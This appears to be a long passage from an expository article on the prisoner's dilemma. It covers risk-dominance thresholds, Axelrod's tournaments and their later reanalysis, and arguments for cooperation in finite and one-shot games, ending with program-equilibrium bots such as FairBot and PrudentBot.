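A hunter who has no idea what the other will do might treat both possibilities as equally likely. Staying for the stag then has an expected payoff of 2, and hunting hare has an expected payoff of 3. In a game like this, the equilibrium whose strategy has the higher expected payoff on that assumption is called risk-dominant, so hunting hare is risk-dominant here. In the table above, grim trigger has an expected payoff of 7.5 and constant defection has 6, so cooperation is risk-dominant.

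The general condition follows from comparing the two plans against each kind of partner. Against grim trigger, cooperating gains (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) in later rounds and gives up T − R in the first. Against constant defection, cooperating loses P − S in the first round, after which both plans pay the same. With even odds, grim trigger does at least as well if

(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R) + (P − S)

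The right-hand side is greed plus fear. Adding R − P to it gives T − S, the full range of payoffs, so the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S) = 1 − K

So in an open series, the higher the K-index, the less prospect of future rounds the players need before cooperation becomes the safer choice. The threshold is 0.6 in game A and 2/7,305, or about 0.00027, in game B. The game B figure is roughly twice the grim-trigger threshold but still tiny.

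*Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives a stricter threshold than the standard one from axioms about how players should select an equilibrium. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023) builds on that work and writes the threshold as (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), which equals 1 − K.

The stricter threshold depends on the payoff S, which the grim-trigger condition ignores. The game with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 has the same K-index as game A, so cooperation becomes the safer choice at the same δ of 0.6. But its grim-trigger threshold is only 1/3, because players gain less from betrayal. When δ is 0.4, players can therefore sustain cooperation in this game but not in game A, though defecting would still be the safer choice. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, criticise economists' models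 of cartels and informal contracts for leaving out what a player gets when cheated. They found that for many combinations of payoffs and δ, every cooperative equilibrium is risk-dominated, so switching from grim trigger to another cooperative strategy would not make cooperation the safer choice.

The weak point of this approach is that it assumes even odds. A very cautious player might look only at the worst outcome of each plan. In the table above, that player would always defect, since cooperating risks a total of 3 instead of 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that such caution suits games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but makes less sense with a partner who may be happy to see you do well. Players may also have reason to think cooperation is more likely than even odds suggest. Andres argues that talking beforehand makes each player more confident, though never certain,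 that the other will cooperate. If Tanya's confidence rises from 50 to 80 percent, the δ she needs in game A falls from 0.6 to about 0.53. It can't fall below 0.5, the threshold for a player who is sure of her partner.

Dal Bó and Fréchette avoid choosing the odds in advance. They calculate how likely a player must think it is that the partner follows grim trigger before cooperating becomes the better plan. This probability is

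p* = (P − S) / [(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) − (T − R) + (P − S)]

The formula applies once δ has reached the grim-trigger threshold, where p* is 100 percent. Below that threshold, no amount of confidence is enough.

| Continuation probability δ | Confidence needed in game A | Confidence needed in game B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | no level is enough | 14% |
| 0.01 | no level is enough | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.014% |
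| 0.6 | 50% | 0.009% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 0.005% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 0.002% |

The researchers call p* the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. The name comes from evolutionary models of a large population in which some people follow grim trigger, the rest always defect, and whichever strategy earns more spreads. If the share following grim trigger starts below p*, it shrinks to nothing, and if it starts above p*, it grows until everyone cooperates. Cooperation is risk-dominant when p* is less than one half. Schaefer objects that p* locates the tipping point but doesn't measure how strongly the population moves away from it on either side.

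This analysis gives a more useful answer than the folk theorem. In game A, whether cooperating is reasonable or reckless depends on how long the relationship is likely to last and how much the players trust each other. In game B, a prisoner who sees a 1 percent chance of another crime should keep silent if there is even a 1.4 percent chance that the partner follows grim trigger rather than always defects. The comparison covers only these two strategies, so a player who expects others would have to recalculate the odds.

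### Axelrod's two tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to find which strategies do well against many different opponents. For the tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), he collected 14 computer programs, mainly from experts in game theory. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were those of game A. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, had the highest average score. The eight "nice" entries, meaning those that were never the first to defect, took the top eight places.

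The entrants in this tournament knew how many rounds each match would last, so by backward induction they should have defected in every round. For the second tournament, Axelrod made the length uncertain by giving each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which implies a median of 200 moves. In practice, he drew five match lengths at random beforehand, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair of programs without telling the entrants. The 62 entrants had seen the results of the first tournament and could design programs to beat tit for tat. Tit for tat won again, as Axelrod reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980).

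A δ of 0.9965 is far above every threshold for game A. A player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection would prefer grim trigger if the chance of a cooperative partner were above about 1 in 575. The tournaments therefore compared strategies when the future was long enough to make cooperation very valuable, and couldn't test how long the future must be to support cooperation.

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to five properties. It never defects first, it retaliates at once, it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, it doesn't try to outscore its opponent, and it is simple enough for others to understand. Tit for tat can never beat its opponent in a single match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won by reaching mutual cooperation with many opponents while losing little to the rest.

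He also checked whether the result depended on which programs happened to enter. He found that an entry's results against five of the programs were enough to predict its overall score, and used those five to calculate what would have happened if particular types of opponent had been much more common. Tit for tat came first in all but one of these hypothetical tournaments. In another simulation, programs with higher scores became more numerous in each generation. Tit for tat led throughout and was still growing faster than any other program after a thousand generations.

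Axelrod and Hamilton, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, applied the theory to living things, from bacteria to primates. An important question in biology is how cooperation could start in a population where everyone defects. A lone tit-for-tat player would do worse than its neighbours, since it loses the first round of every match and never makes up the loss. A small cluster can do better. In game A with δ at 0.9, a tit-for-tat player earns an expected 30 points against another one and 9 against a constant defector, while defectors earn 10 against each other. The tit-for-tat players therefore outscore the defectors around them once slightly more than 1 in 21 of their matches are with each other.

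### How far tit for tat's success depended on its opponents

No strategy is best against every set of opponents. Constant defection does best against programs that ignore their opponents' moves, but never defecting is best when all the other programs follow grim trigger. A strategy's success in a tournament therefore depends partly on which programs it met.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original code of all 63 programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31 percent. It mostly plays tit for tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile. Some programs made random choices, so with different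 luck Axelrod might well have announced a different winner.

The programs also cooperated on 75 percent of moves on average, and the top ones almost always cooperated with each other. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the publicity around the first tournament, after which many entrants wrote programs that resembled tit for tat or worked well with it.

Adding a few new opponents made little difference. The researchers took 209 other strategies from a modern software library and added every possible group of one, two, three or four to the original field, which gave almost 79 million tournaments. Tit for tat won between 61 and 85 percent of them, depending on the size of the group. When they added all 209 at once, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, finished only 16th out of 272. Eleven of the 15 strategies above it had been trained by computer algorithms rather than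 designed by people. The top strategies cooperated strongly with each other but took advantage of weaker opponents.

Tit for tat also lost its lead when the design changed in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a mid-2000s competition that closely followed Axelrod's rules, in which tit for tat finished 14th out of 50. The winner, Adaptive Pavlov, played tit for tat for six rounds to identify its opponent and then switched to the best reply. This worked because its designer correctly guessed what kinds of programs would enter. In another reanalysis, researchers divided the programs from the first tournament into random groups and held a final between the group winners. The programs that had originally come second and sixth did considerably better than tit for tat.

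These results undermine the idea that tit for tat is the best strategy, and they show that a successful strategy doesn't have to be simple. They weaken the case for cooperating much less, because the strategies that overtook tit for tat still cooperated most of the time. In the tournament with 272 programs, the top 16 cooperated on 70 to 82 percent of their moves.

The severity of betrayal also matters. Axelrod used the payoffs of game A in both tournaments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kretz (2011) found that among programs that remember only a few moves, the relative success of different strategies changed with the payoffs. Tit for tat's victories are therefore evidence about betrayals of one size, and a tournament with the payoffs of game B might rank the same programs differently.

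## The case for cooperating in a series with a known end

Backward induction leads to constant defection whether the series has 100 rounds or a million, as long as both players reason perfectly and are certain that the other does too. Many game theorists see this as a reason to question those assumptions. If the players reason slightly imperfectly, or are slightly unsure of each other, they can have good reason to cooperate in all but the last rounds of a long series.

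John Nash suggested this in his comments on the 1950 experiment, in which Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a lopsided version of the dilemma 100 times for pennies. If both had always defected, one would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents, while if both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and $1. They earned 40 and 65 cents, which Flood and Dresher took as evidence against the idea that people play equilibrium strategies.

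*On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reprints Nash's reply, in which he argued that the experiment tested one long game of 100 rounds rather than 100 separate games. Constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium, but he thought that two grim triggers were "very nearly at equilibrium". The payoffs support his view. The best reply to grim trigger was to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which would have gained one player half a cent and the other a cent, or 1 percent of what each would have earned from constant cooperation.

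Nash also doubted that anybody could reason backwards through so many rounds. He mentioned the "Hangman's Paradox", in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will hang on a day he does not expect, and the prisoner rules out each day, starting with the last. Nash expected people to play roughly as if the end were unknown, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end" and a few earlier defections to test the opponent. He was struck by how much money the players had failed to collect. "One would have thought them more rational," he wrote. Flood and Dresher kept to their own interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the philosopher Brian Skyrms, describes Nash's remarks as containing early versions of approximate equilibrium and bounded rationality.

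### Players who ignore small gains

In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than some small amount by changing strategy alone. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), Roy Radner used this idea to show that firms can keep up a cartel in an industry with a limited life if they settle for replies that are close to the best one.

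The prisoner's dilemma works in the same way. Suppose both players follow grim trigger for H rounds. A player who defects with k rounds still to come gains T − R in that round and loses R − P in each of the k rounds that follow, so the best time to defect is the last round. Defecting then gains T − R in total, or (T − R)/H per round. In game A this is 2/H, so players who ignore gains of up to 0.01 points per round can cooperate throughout any series of at least 200 rounds. With the sentences of game B, defecting on the last of 100 crimes shortens a player's sentences by an average of about 14 minutes per crime.

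These figures look small partly because they spread one gain over the whole series. In *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026) distinguish between how players value the gain at the start and how they value it at the moment of defection. In one of their examples, a series lasts 20 rounds, defection gains 5 points, and a player discounts payoffs by 10 percent per round. At the start, the player values a betrayal in the last round at only 0.675 points, but when that round arrives, the betrayal is worth the full 5. Without discounting, the total gain is T − R from either point of view, however long the series.

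This objection is strong in game A, where a player has to give up 2 of a possible 5 points in the last round. The 199 earlier rounds don't make that sacrifice any smaller. The objection is much weaker in game B, where the player gives up one day when 7,303 days are at stake.

The last round is also less of a problem when players can cooperate by degrees, as firms can when they set prices. A firm that already charges its most profitable price loses almost nothing by raising it slightly, but its rival gains noticeably. Each small step towards cooperation therefore has payoffs like those of game B. *Cooperation for pennies* (Conlon, 1996) found that in "smooth" games like this, very small amounts of irrationality can support full cooperation until very near the end.

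In *Games With Tolerant Players*, Ghosh and Halpern (2017) apply tolerance to a single round and assume that it varies from person to person. Each player chooses only moves whose payoff is within their tolerance of the best reply's payoff. In game B, anyone who would tolerate a day in jail can keep silent, whatever the partner does. In game A, the tolerance needed to cooperate depends on what others do. Defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so it gains 1 + α on average if a share α of the population cooperates. If tolerances are spread evenly between 0 and 3 points, half the population can cooperate in equilibrium, because the average gain from defecting is then 1.5 points and half the population has at least that much tolerance.

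Such players may no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Ghosh and Halpern suggest that people may be tolerant because they are indifferent between slightly different payoffs, or because switching away from a recommended strategy takes effort. In either case, the payoff table leaves out something that matters to the player. This objection is weaker for a player who wants the extra day of freedom but doesn't bother to look for the best strategy.

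### Players with too little memory to count the rounds

A player who wants to defect only in the last round has to know when that round has come. The mathematician Abraham Neyman studied players whose strategies must run on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the machine's move, and that state and the partner's move together determine the next state. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. Cooperating for 99 rounds with a partner who also cooperates, and then defecting in the 100th, takes 100 states, because the machine can count rounds only by using a different state for each one.

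Suppose each machine has m states, fewer than the number of rounds. If it has cooperated with a cooperating partner for m rounds, it has begun to repeat its states and will go on cooperating. The latest it can begin to defect is therefore round m, which leaves H − m rounds of punishment. Two grim triggers are an exact equilibrium between such machines if

(H − m)(R − P) ≥ T − R

In both games A and B, the machines need only be one state short. In game A, defecting in the second-to-last round gains 2 points and then loses 2.

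This is a weak model of people, since almost anyone can count to 100 or use a calendar. Neyman's 1985 theorem is more impressive because it also covers machines that can count. His paper *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states that, for any positive whole number k, if the number of rounds H is large enough and each machine has between H^(1/k) and H^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. With k = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the upper limit would be a billion states, far more than a machine needs for counting. The equilibrium therefore has to use up the spare memory by having the players follow intricate, partly random patterns of moves. A machine that keeps track of these patterns has too few states left to count down to the end.

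Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1994 that limiting only one player's memory can be enough to allow cooperation, as long as the limit grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. If both players have exponentially large memories, the limits have no effect and both players always defect. A machine with a separate state for every possible record of its partner's moves in a series of 100 rounds would need about 10³⁰ states.

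Players with perfect memories may still be unsure how long the series will last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Neyman, 1999) shows that they can cooperate even if the length is very nearly common knowledge, for example when the series will almost certainly last exactly 100 rounds. But *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) points out that this requires some chance, however small, that the series will exceed any given length. Neyman's result therefore doesn't answer Kavka's argument, which assumes that both players know an upper limit.

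### A small chance that the partner plays tit for tat

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, keep perfect reasoning, perfect memory and a known last round, and relax only the assumption that both players are certain of each other's selfishness. Suppose Cinque thinks Tanya is probably as selfish as he is, but that there is a small probability ε that she mechanically plays tit for tat. Tanya knows which kind of player she is.

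In game B, a 1 in 1,000 chance that Tanya plays tit for tat is enough to change nearly the whole series of 100 crimes. At crime 100, a selfish player testifies. At crime 99, a selfish Tanya also testifies, since Cinque will testify at the next crime whatever she does. Keeping silent at crime 99 adds one day to Cinque's sentence. But if Tanya plays tit for tat, his silence makes her keep silent at crime 100, where he can testify and go free instead of serving 7,304 days. Keeping silent at crime 99 is therefore worthwhile for him if ε, the chance that she plays tit for tat, is above 1/7,304.

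A selfish Tanya can foresee this at crime 98. If she testifies, she shows that she is not a tit-for-tat player, and both will testify at every remaining crime. If she keeps silent, she serves one day, but Cinque learns nothing about her and will keep silent at crime 99, where she can betray him and go free. She has the same reason to protect her reputation at every earlier crime, so she imitates tit for tat from the start. Cinque realises that a selfish Tanya would do this, but he keeps silent because either kind would retaliate if he testified. They cooperate for 98 crimes, and only the last two involve betrayal.

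The end of the series is more complicated in game A. With two rounds left, Cinque will cooperate only if he thinks there is at least a one in three chance that Tanya plays tit for tat. If the chance is lower, the players must begin to defect earlier. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the series, but they don't calculate exactly what happens in the final rounds.

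Their proof uses the rescaled payoffs T = 1 + g, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −ℓ. Suppose n rounds are left and Tanya has so far played as a tit-for-tat player would. Cinque could cooperate until she first defects and then defect for the rest of the series. Against a tit-for-tat player this earns him n, and against a selfish Tanya it loses him at most ℓ. His expected payoff is therefore at least εn − ℓ, which is large if enough rounds remain, even if ε is tiny.

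A selfish Tanya can get nearly as much by playing tit for tat, because a tit-for-tat player's total never falls far below the partner's. If she defects against a cooperating Cinque, she gets at most 1 + g now and nothing later. Putting these limits together, Kreps and colleagues show that she is certain to imitate tit for tat as long as the number of rounds left is greater than

2 + (2 + 2g + 4ℓ)/ε

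If ε is 1 percent, this is 602 rounds in game A and about 202 in game B. If ε is 10 percent, it is 62 and about 22.

Cinque could still defect earlier than this. But Tanya would retaliate, and he would lose more than he gained from each spell of defection, so there is a limit to how often he can do it in equilibrium. In equilibria that could not be improved for one player without harming the other, neither player defects until just before the final stretch. With a 1 percent chance of tit for tat in game A, they would cooperate in at least 99.9 percent of a million rounds. The result guarantees nothing in a series of 100 rounds unless ε is larger. The limits are very loose, though. In game B, the formula allows for defection in about the last 200 crimes at a chance of 1 percent, but there is an equilibrium with defection in only two.

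Cinque and Tanya can cooperate even if he knows that she is selfish, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She then plays tit for tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he acts as if she had succeeded because this benefits him too. Kreps and colleagues show that the same thing can happen if she knows that he knows, but he isn't sure that she does, and that further layers of doubt can be added in the same way. This is a serious difficulty for backward induction, which relies on the players having no such doubts at any level.

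### Players who follow one rule throughout

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 21 September 2026) introduces the simple Nash equilibrium (SNE), which restricts players in another way. Each player has a fixed set of "modes", or ways of choosing a move, and gives each mode a probability. At every decision, the player draws a mode at random with these same probabilities. A pair of these probability choices is an SNE if neither player can gain by changing only their own.

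Seven uses two modes for the prisoner's dilemma. A player either follows grim trigger or does the opposite, defecting if nobody has defected yet and cooperating otherwise. The player chooses a single probability of following grim trigger and must use it in every round, including the last.

This rules out the usual plan of cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. A player who wants a 1 percent chance of defecting in round 100 must also accept a 1 percent chance in every earlier round. If the probability is very small, the first betrayal is about equally likely to come in any round, so on average (H − 1)/2 rounds of punishment follow it. The player gains T − R once and loses R − P in each of those later rounds. With a larger probability, the first betrayal tends to come sooner and costs more. Always following grim trigger is therefore an SNE for both players exactly when

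(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R)

In game A this becomes 2(H − 1) ≥ 4, so a series of three rounds is long enough. In game B it becomes 7,303(H − 1) ≥ 2, so two crimes are enough. In a spree of 100 crimes, a player with a tiny chance of betraying at each one could expect a betrayal to save one day in prison and add about 361,500 days.

The theorem is correct, but it depends heavily on the choice of modes. If they were "cooperate" and "defect", neither player's moves would depend on what the other had done. Defecting would then be best in every round, and the case for cooperation would disappear. Seven's modes also make constant defection impossible. A player who defects in round 1 by doing the opposite of grim trigger would have to follow grim trigger from then on to keep defecting, but the probabilities can't change between rounds. The model therefore leaves out the strategy that backward induction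 recommends. The model may suit people whose habits are too fixed to make an exception in the last round, but Tanya and Cinque know when they have reached crime 100 and are free to treat it differently.

Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, raised a similar problem with Axelrod's evolutionary simulation. Its limited set of strategies produced many equilibria of pure cooperation and none of pure defection. Nachbar ran new simulations that kept the equilibrium structure of the finite game. In these, cooperation eventually died out, but partial cooperation could last a long time first.

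### How the size of the betrayal matters

The payoffs play a different role in each of these arguments. In the table, m is the number of states in a machine and ε is the chance that the partner plays tit for tat.

| Departure from the standard assumptions | What cooperation requires | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring small gains | tolerance of (T − R)/H per round | 0.02 points if H is 100 | 14 minutes if H is 100 |
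| Limited memory | (H − m)(R − P) ≥ T − R | one state too few to count | one state too few to count |
| Doubt about the partner, with ε at 1 percent | more than 2 + (2 + 2g + 4ℓ)/ε rounds left | 602 rounds | 202 crimes |
| One rule throughout | (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R) | 3 rounds | 2 crimes |

Because the unit of payoff is arbitrary, a tolerance is more meaningful as a fraction of R − P. Averaged over 100 rounds, the gain from betraying in the last round is 1 percent of R − P in game A and about 0.00014 percent in game B.

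The memory and SNE conditions both compare the gain from one betrayal with the loss when cooperation collapses. Neither condition includes S, the payoff for being betrayed, and nor does the grim-trigger threshold for an open series. The reputation argument includes S, through ℓ, because Cinque must risk cooperating with somebody who may be about to betray him. Small values of g and ℓ reduce the limit by only about two thirds between game A and game B. Most of the limit comes from ε, although the exact equilibrium for game B suggests that a more precise limit would depend more on severity.

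The harm to the victim, R − S, matters more if players come to care about each other. In one of Milchtaich and Weiss's models, each round of cooperation makes players give less weight to their own payoff and more to the average of both players' payoffs. If the weight on their own payoff falls by 1 percent a round, betrayal becomes unattractive after one round of cooperation in game B and after 161 rounds in game A. If the series is long enough for this to happen, cooperating in every round, including the last, is an equilibrium, because the players' preferences have changed by then and they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

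### Uncooperative equilibria remain

Most of these departures make cooperation possible but no more likely than other outcomes. Constant defection is an exact equilibrium of the series, so it is also an approximate one, however tolerant the players are. Ghosh and Halpern prove that greater tolerance never removes an equilibrium from their model, though it can add new ones.

Limited memory has a similar drawback. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Neyman, 1998) gives the general result that as the series and the machines grow, with memory growing more slowly than exponentially, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach the full range that the folk theorem allows in an endless series. That range includes the payoffs from mutual cooperation, but also those from the arrangement in which Tanya defects in every second round and Cinque always cooperates. Slight uncertainty about the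 number of rounds allows the same range. A player who accepts either argument still needs a reason to expect the partner to choose the cooperative equilibrium.

The reputation argument is stronger in this respect. If Cinque thinks Tanya might play tit for tat, every equilibrium that Kreps and colleagues consider limits defection, so the two can't defect in every round of a long enough series. But this depends on what he suspects. If he thought she might be a stubborn player who defects in every second round and never forgives him for refusing to put up with it, a selfish Tanya would have a reason to imitate that player instead.

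Kreps and colleagues also consider a milder suspicion, that the other player might enjoy mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to betrayal. If each player suspects this of the other, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria in which they don't. If only one player has this suspicion, both defect throughout.

The case for cooperating in a long finite series is therefore strongest for players who have some reason to think their partner may reciprocate. It is more plausible that a partner is playing tit for tat than most other strategies, since tit for tat is simple and had just won Axelrod's tournament when Kreps and colleagues wrote. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in an experiment and found that it predicted behaviour well.

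## The case for cooperating in a single round between similar or readable players

In a single round, players have no later retaliation to fear and no reputation to protect, but two arguments for cooperating remain. The first applies to players who think so much alike that each can treat their own choice as evidence about the other's. The second applies to players, usually computer programs, that can read each other's decision rules before they move.

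### Players who reason alike

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter put the dilemma to 20 people. Each made a single choice that applied against all 19 others, with the payoffs of game A in dollars. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57, and if everyone had defected, $19. Fourteen people defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each.

Hofstadter thought the defectors had missed a step. All the players face the same problem, so if reason alone settles the answer, they will all reach the same one, just as two pupils who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. A player should therefore compare only the outcomes in which everybody makes the same choice, and the best of these is universal cooperation. He called players superrational if they reason this way and expect the others to do the same. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz,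 Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to an argument that Anatol Rapoport had already made in the 1960s.

The argument is easiest to see with replicas. Suppose Cinque is an exact duplicate of Tanya, in an identical cell, and both reason deterministically. Then either both keep silent or both testify. With the sentences of game B, Tanya can expect one day in jail if she keeps silent and 7,304 days if she testifies.

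Real partners are less alike. Let q now stand for the probability that Cinque makes the same move as Tanya, whichever move she makes. Her expected payoff is

qR + (1 − q)S if she cooperates, and

qP + (1 − q)T if she defects.

Cooperating is at least as good when q(R − P) ≥ (1 − q)(T − S). Dividing both sides by T − S turns this into qK ≥ 1 − q, where K is the K-index, and so

q ≥ 1/(1 + K)

The threshold is about 0.714 in game A and 0.50007 in game B. When a betrayal gains little compared with what is at stake, a partner who matches Tanya's choice barely more than half the time is similar enough to justify cooperating.

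Tanya has a reason to keep silent only if she thinks Cinque is more likely to keep silent when she does than when she testifies. In game B, her silence adds one day to her sentence and his takes off 7,304, so a difference of 1 in 7,304 between the two probabilities is enough. A high rate of matching doesn't guarantee such a difference, because it may hold for only one of her moves. If 90 percent of suspects testify for reasons of their own, a suspect who testifies will match their partner 90 percent of the time, but one who keeps silent will do so only 10 percent of the time. Cinque's chance of keeping silent is then 10 percent whatever Tanya does, so she has no reason to keep silent.

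Ilan Fischer, of the University of Haifa, built a theory of human behaviour on the same threshold. It predicts that people cooperate when the similarity they see between themselves and the other player exceeds it. In an experiment with 215 students, 47 percent cooperated when the researchers led them to see their opponent as similar, and 29 percent when the researchers suggested the opposite. Cooperation was also higher in a game with a threshold of 0.63 (46 percent) than in one with a threshold of 0.8 (30 percent). Both differences fit the theory, but people may also be more generous towards those who resemble them, without predicting how their opponents will act.

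### The same puzzle as Newcomb's problem

Philosophers usually discuss this kind of reasoning through Newcomb's problem. A person may take or leave $1,000 in a transparent box. Either way, they also get an opaque box, which holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected them to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. The person's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. People who leave the $1,000 usually get the $1 million, but taking the $1,000 always makes a person $1,000 richer than leaving it would have.

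Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each of two players may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves their $1,000. If the players are Tanya and Cinque, Cinque's decision replaces the prediction in Tanya's problem. It is evidence about what she will do, but she cannot influence it. Lewis pointed out that nobody has to make an actual prediction. A replica facing the same choice would do, whether a human duplicate or a computer simulation, and the most readily available replica is another person in the same position.

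With Lewis's sums of money, people who go by the evidence should leave the thousand even if the replica is a poor one, as long as they think its reliability, averaged over the two choices, is above 0.5005. The formula 1/(1 + K) gives the same figure for his payoffs.

Some philosophers deny that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) discusses the objection that Lewis ignored differences in what the players can know. For example, a person facing Newcomb's predictor usually has a long record of correct predictions to rely on, while Tanya has to guess how much Cinque is like her. This makes q harder for Tanya to estimate, but it doesn't change what follows from a given value of q.

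### The causal theorist's reply

Lewis would have taken the thousand, and he would have testified no matter how alike the prisoners were. He accepted that a prisoner who keeps silent probably has a partner who does too, but he denied that this is a reason to keep silent.

His view is known as causal decision theory. Causal theorists judge an act by what it would bring about, while evidential theorists judge it by what a person could expect on learning that they had done it. The derivation of 1/(1 + K) is evidential because it sets the probability of Cinque's silence at q if Tanya keeps silent and at 1 − q if she testifies, although nothing she does can affect his choice. A causal theorist uses the same probability in both cases, so the dominance argument still holds, and testifying in game B shortens her sentence by a day. This is true even if Cinque is a perfect duplicate of Tanya. Her testimony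 would then prove that he is testifying too, but he would have done so anyway, and keeping silent would only have added a day to her sentence.

The causal theorist can also accept Hofstadter's premise that rational players all reach the same answer. If that answer is to defect, they will all defect. Hofstadter needs a further premise, that the rational choice is the one with the best outcome when everyone makes it, and the causal theorist rejects this.

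Defenders of cooperation can point out that pairs of evidential reasoners serve one day each, while pairs of causal reasoners serve almost 20 years. The causal theorist replies that the evidential reasoners did well because their partners kept silent, and that any one of them would have gone free by testifying. Tanya might sensibly wish to be someone whose duplicates keep silent. If she could take a pill before the duplication that would make her such a person, even a causal theorist would advise her to take it, because her choice would affect what both she and her duplicate do. Once they are in their cells, her choice can no longer affect what her duplicate does.

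*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) uses Lewis's comparison to argue that taking the thousand is right in a single game but wrong if the game repeats indefinitely. It therefore supports defection in a single round. More facts about how alike two prisoners are would not settle the dispute, since Lewis would testify at any value of q. Limited severity does change what is at stake. In game B, the causal theorist gives up very strong evidence of a short sentence to save one day.

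### Programs that read each other

The causal objection fails if Tanya's choice can affect Cinque's. Suppose each prisoner chooses a computer program to make the decision, and each program receives the other's code before it moves. A change in Tanya's program can then change what Cinque's program does. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium between such programs a "program equilibrium".

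His example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code matches its own character for character, and defects otherwise. If both prisoners submit it, both cooperate. If Tanya submits anything else, Cinque's program defects, so she gets at most P instead of the R she would have got by submitting the matching program. The same is true for Cinque, so neither prisoner can gain by switching. Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot and note that two other researchers had described it earlier.

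CliqueBot is brittle because one extra space in the code makes two otherwise identical programs defect. A list of acceptable partners would help a little, but someone would have to write it in advance. Running the other program to see what it does doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues used mathematical proof instead. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which one can also express statements about programs.

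A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves the circularity that arises when two FairBots play each other, each looking for a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it. By Löb's theorem, if Peano Arithmetic proves the statement "if X has a proof, then X is true", then it also proves X. For most statements X, however, no proof of that conditional exists.

For two FairBots, perhaps written in different programming languages, the argument goes as follows.

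1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes B true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. This conditional statement follows from the two programs' code, and Peano Arithmetic proves it.
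4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" therefore has a proof. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. Two FairBots cooperate, though mutual defection might have seemed just as consistent, because a FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its partner will cooperate, so it never receives S as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, where defecting would earn more. PrudentBot, a second program by the same researchers, earns that higher payoff by requiring two proofs before it cooperates, one that the other program will cooperate with it and one that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

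The second proof needs a stronger system. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that the defector cooperates. This holds only if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since a contradiction would let it prove anything. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot's second search adds that consistency as an axiom.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
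|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | betrays it | both defect | both cooperate | both defect | both defect |
| FairBot | both cooperate | both defect | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | betrays it | both defect | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |

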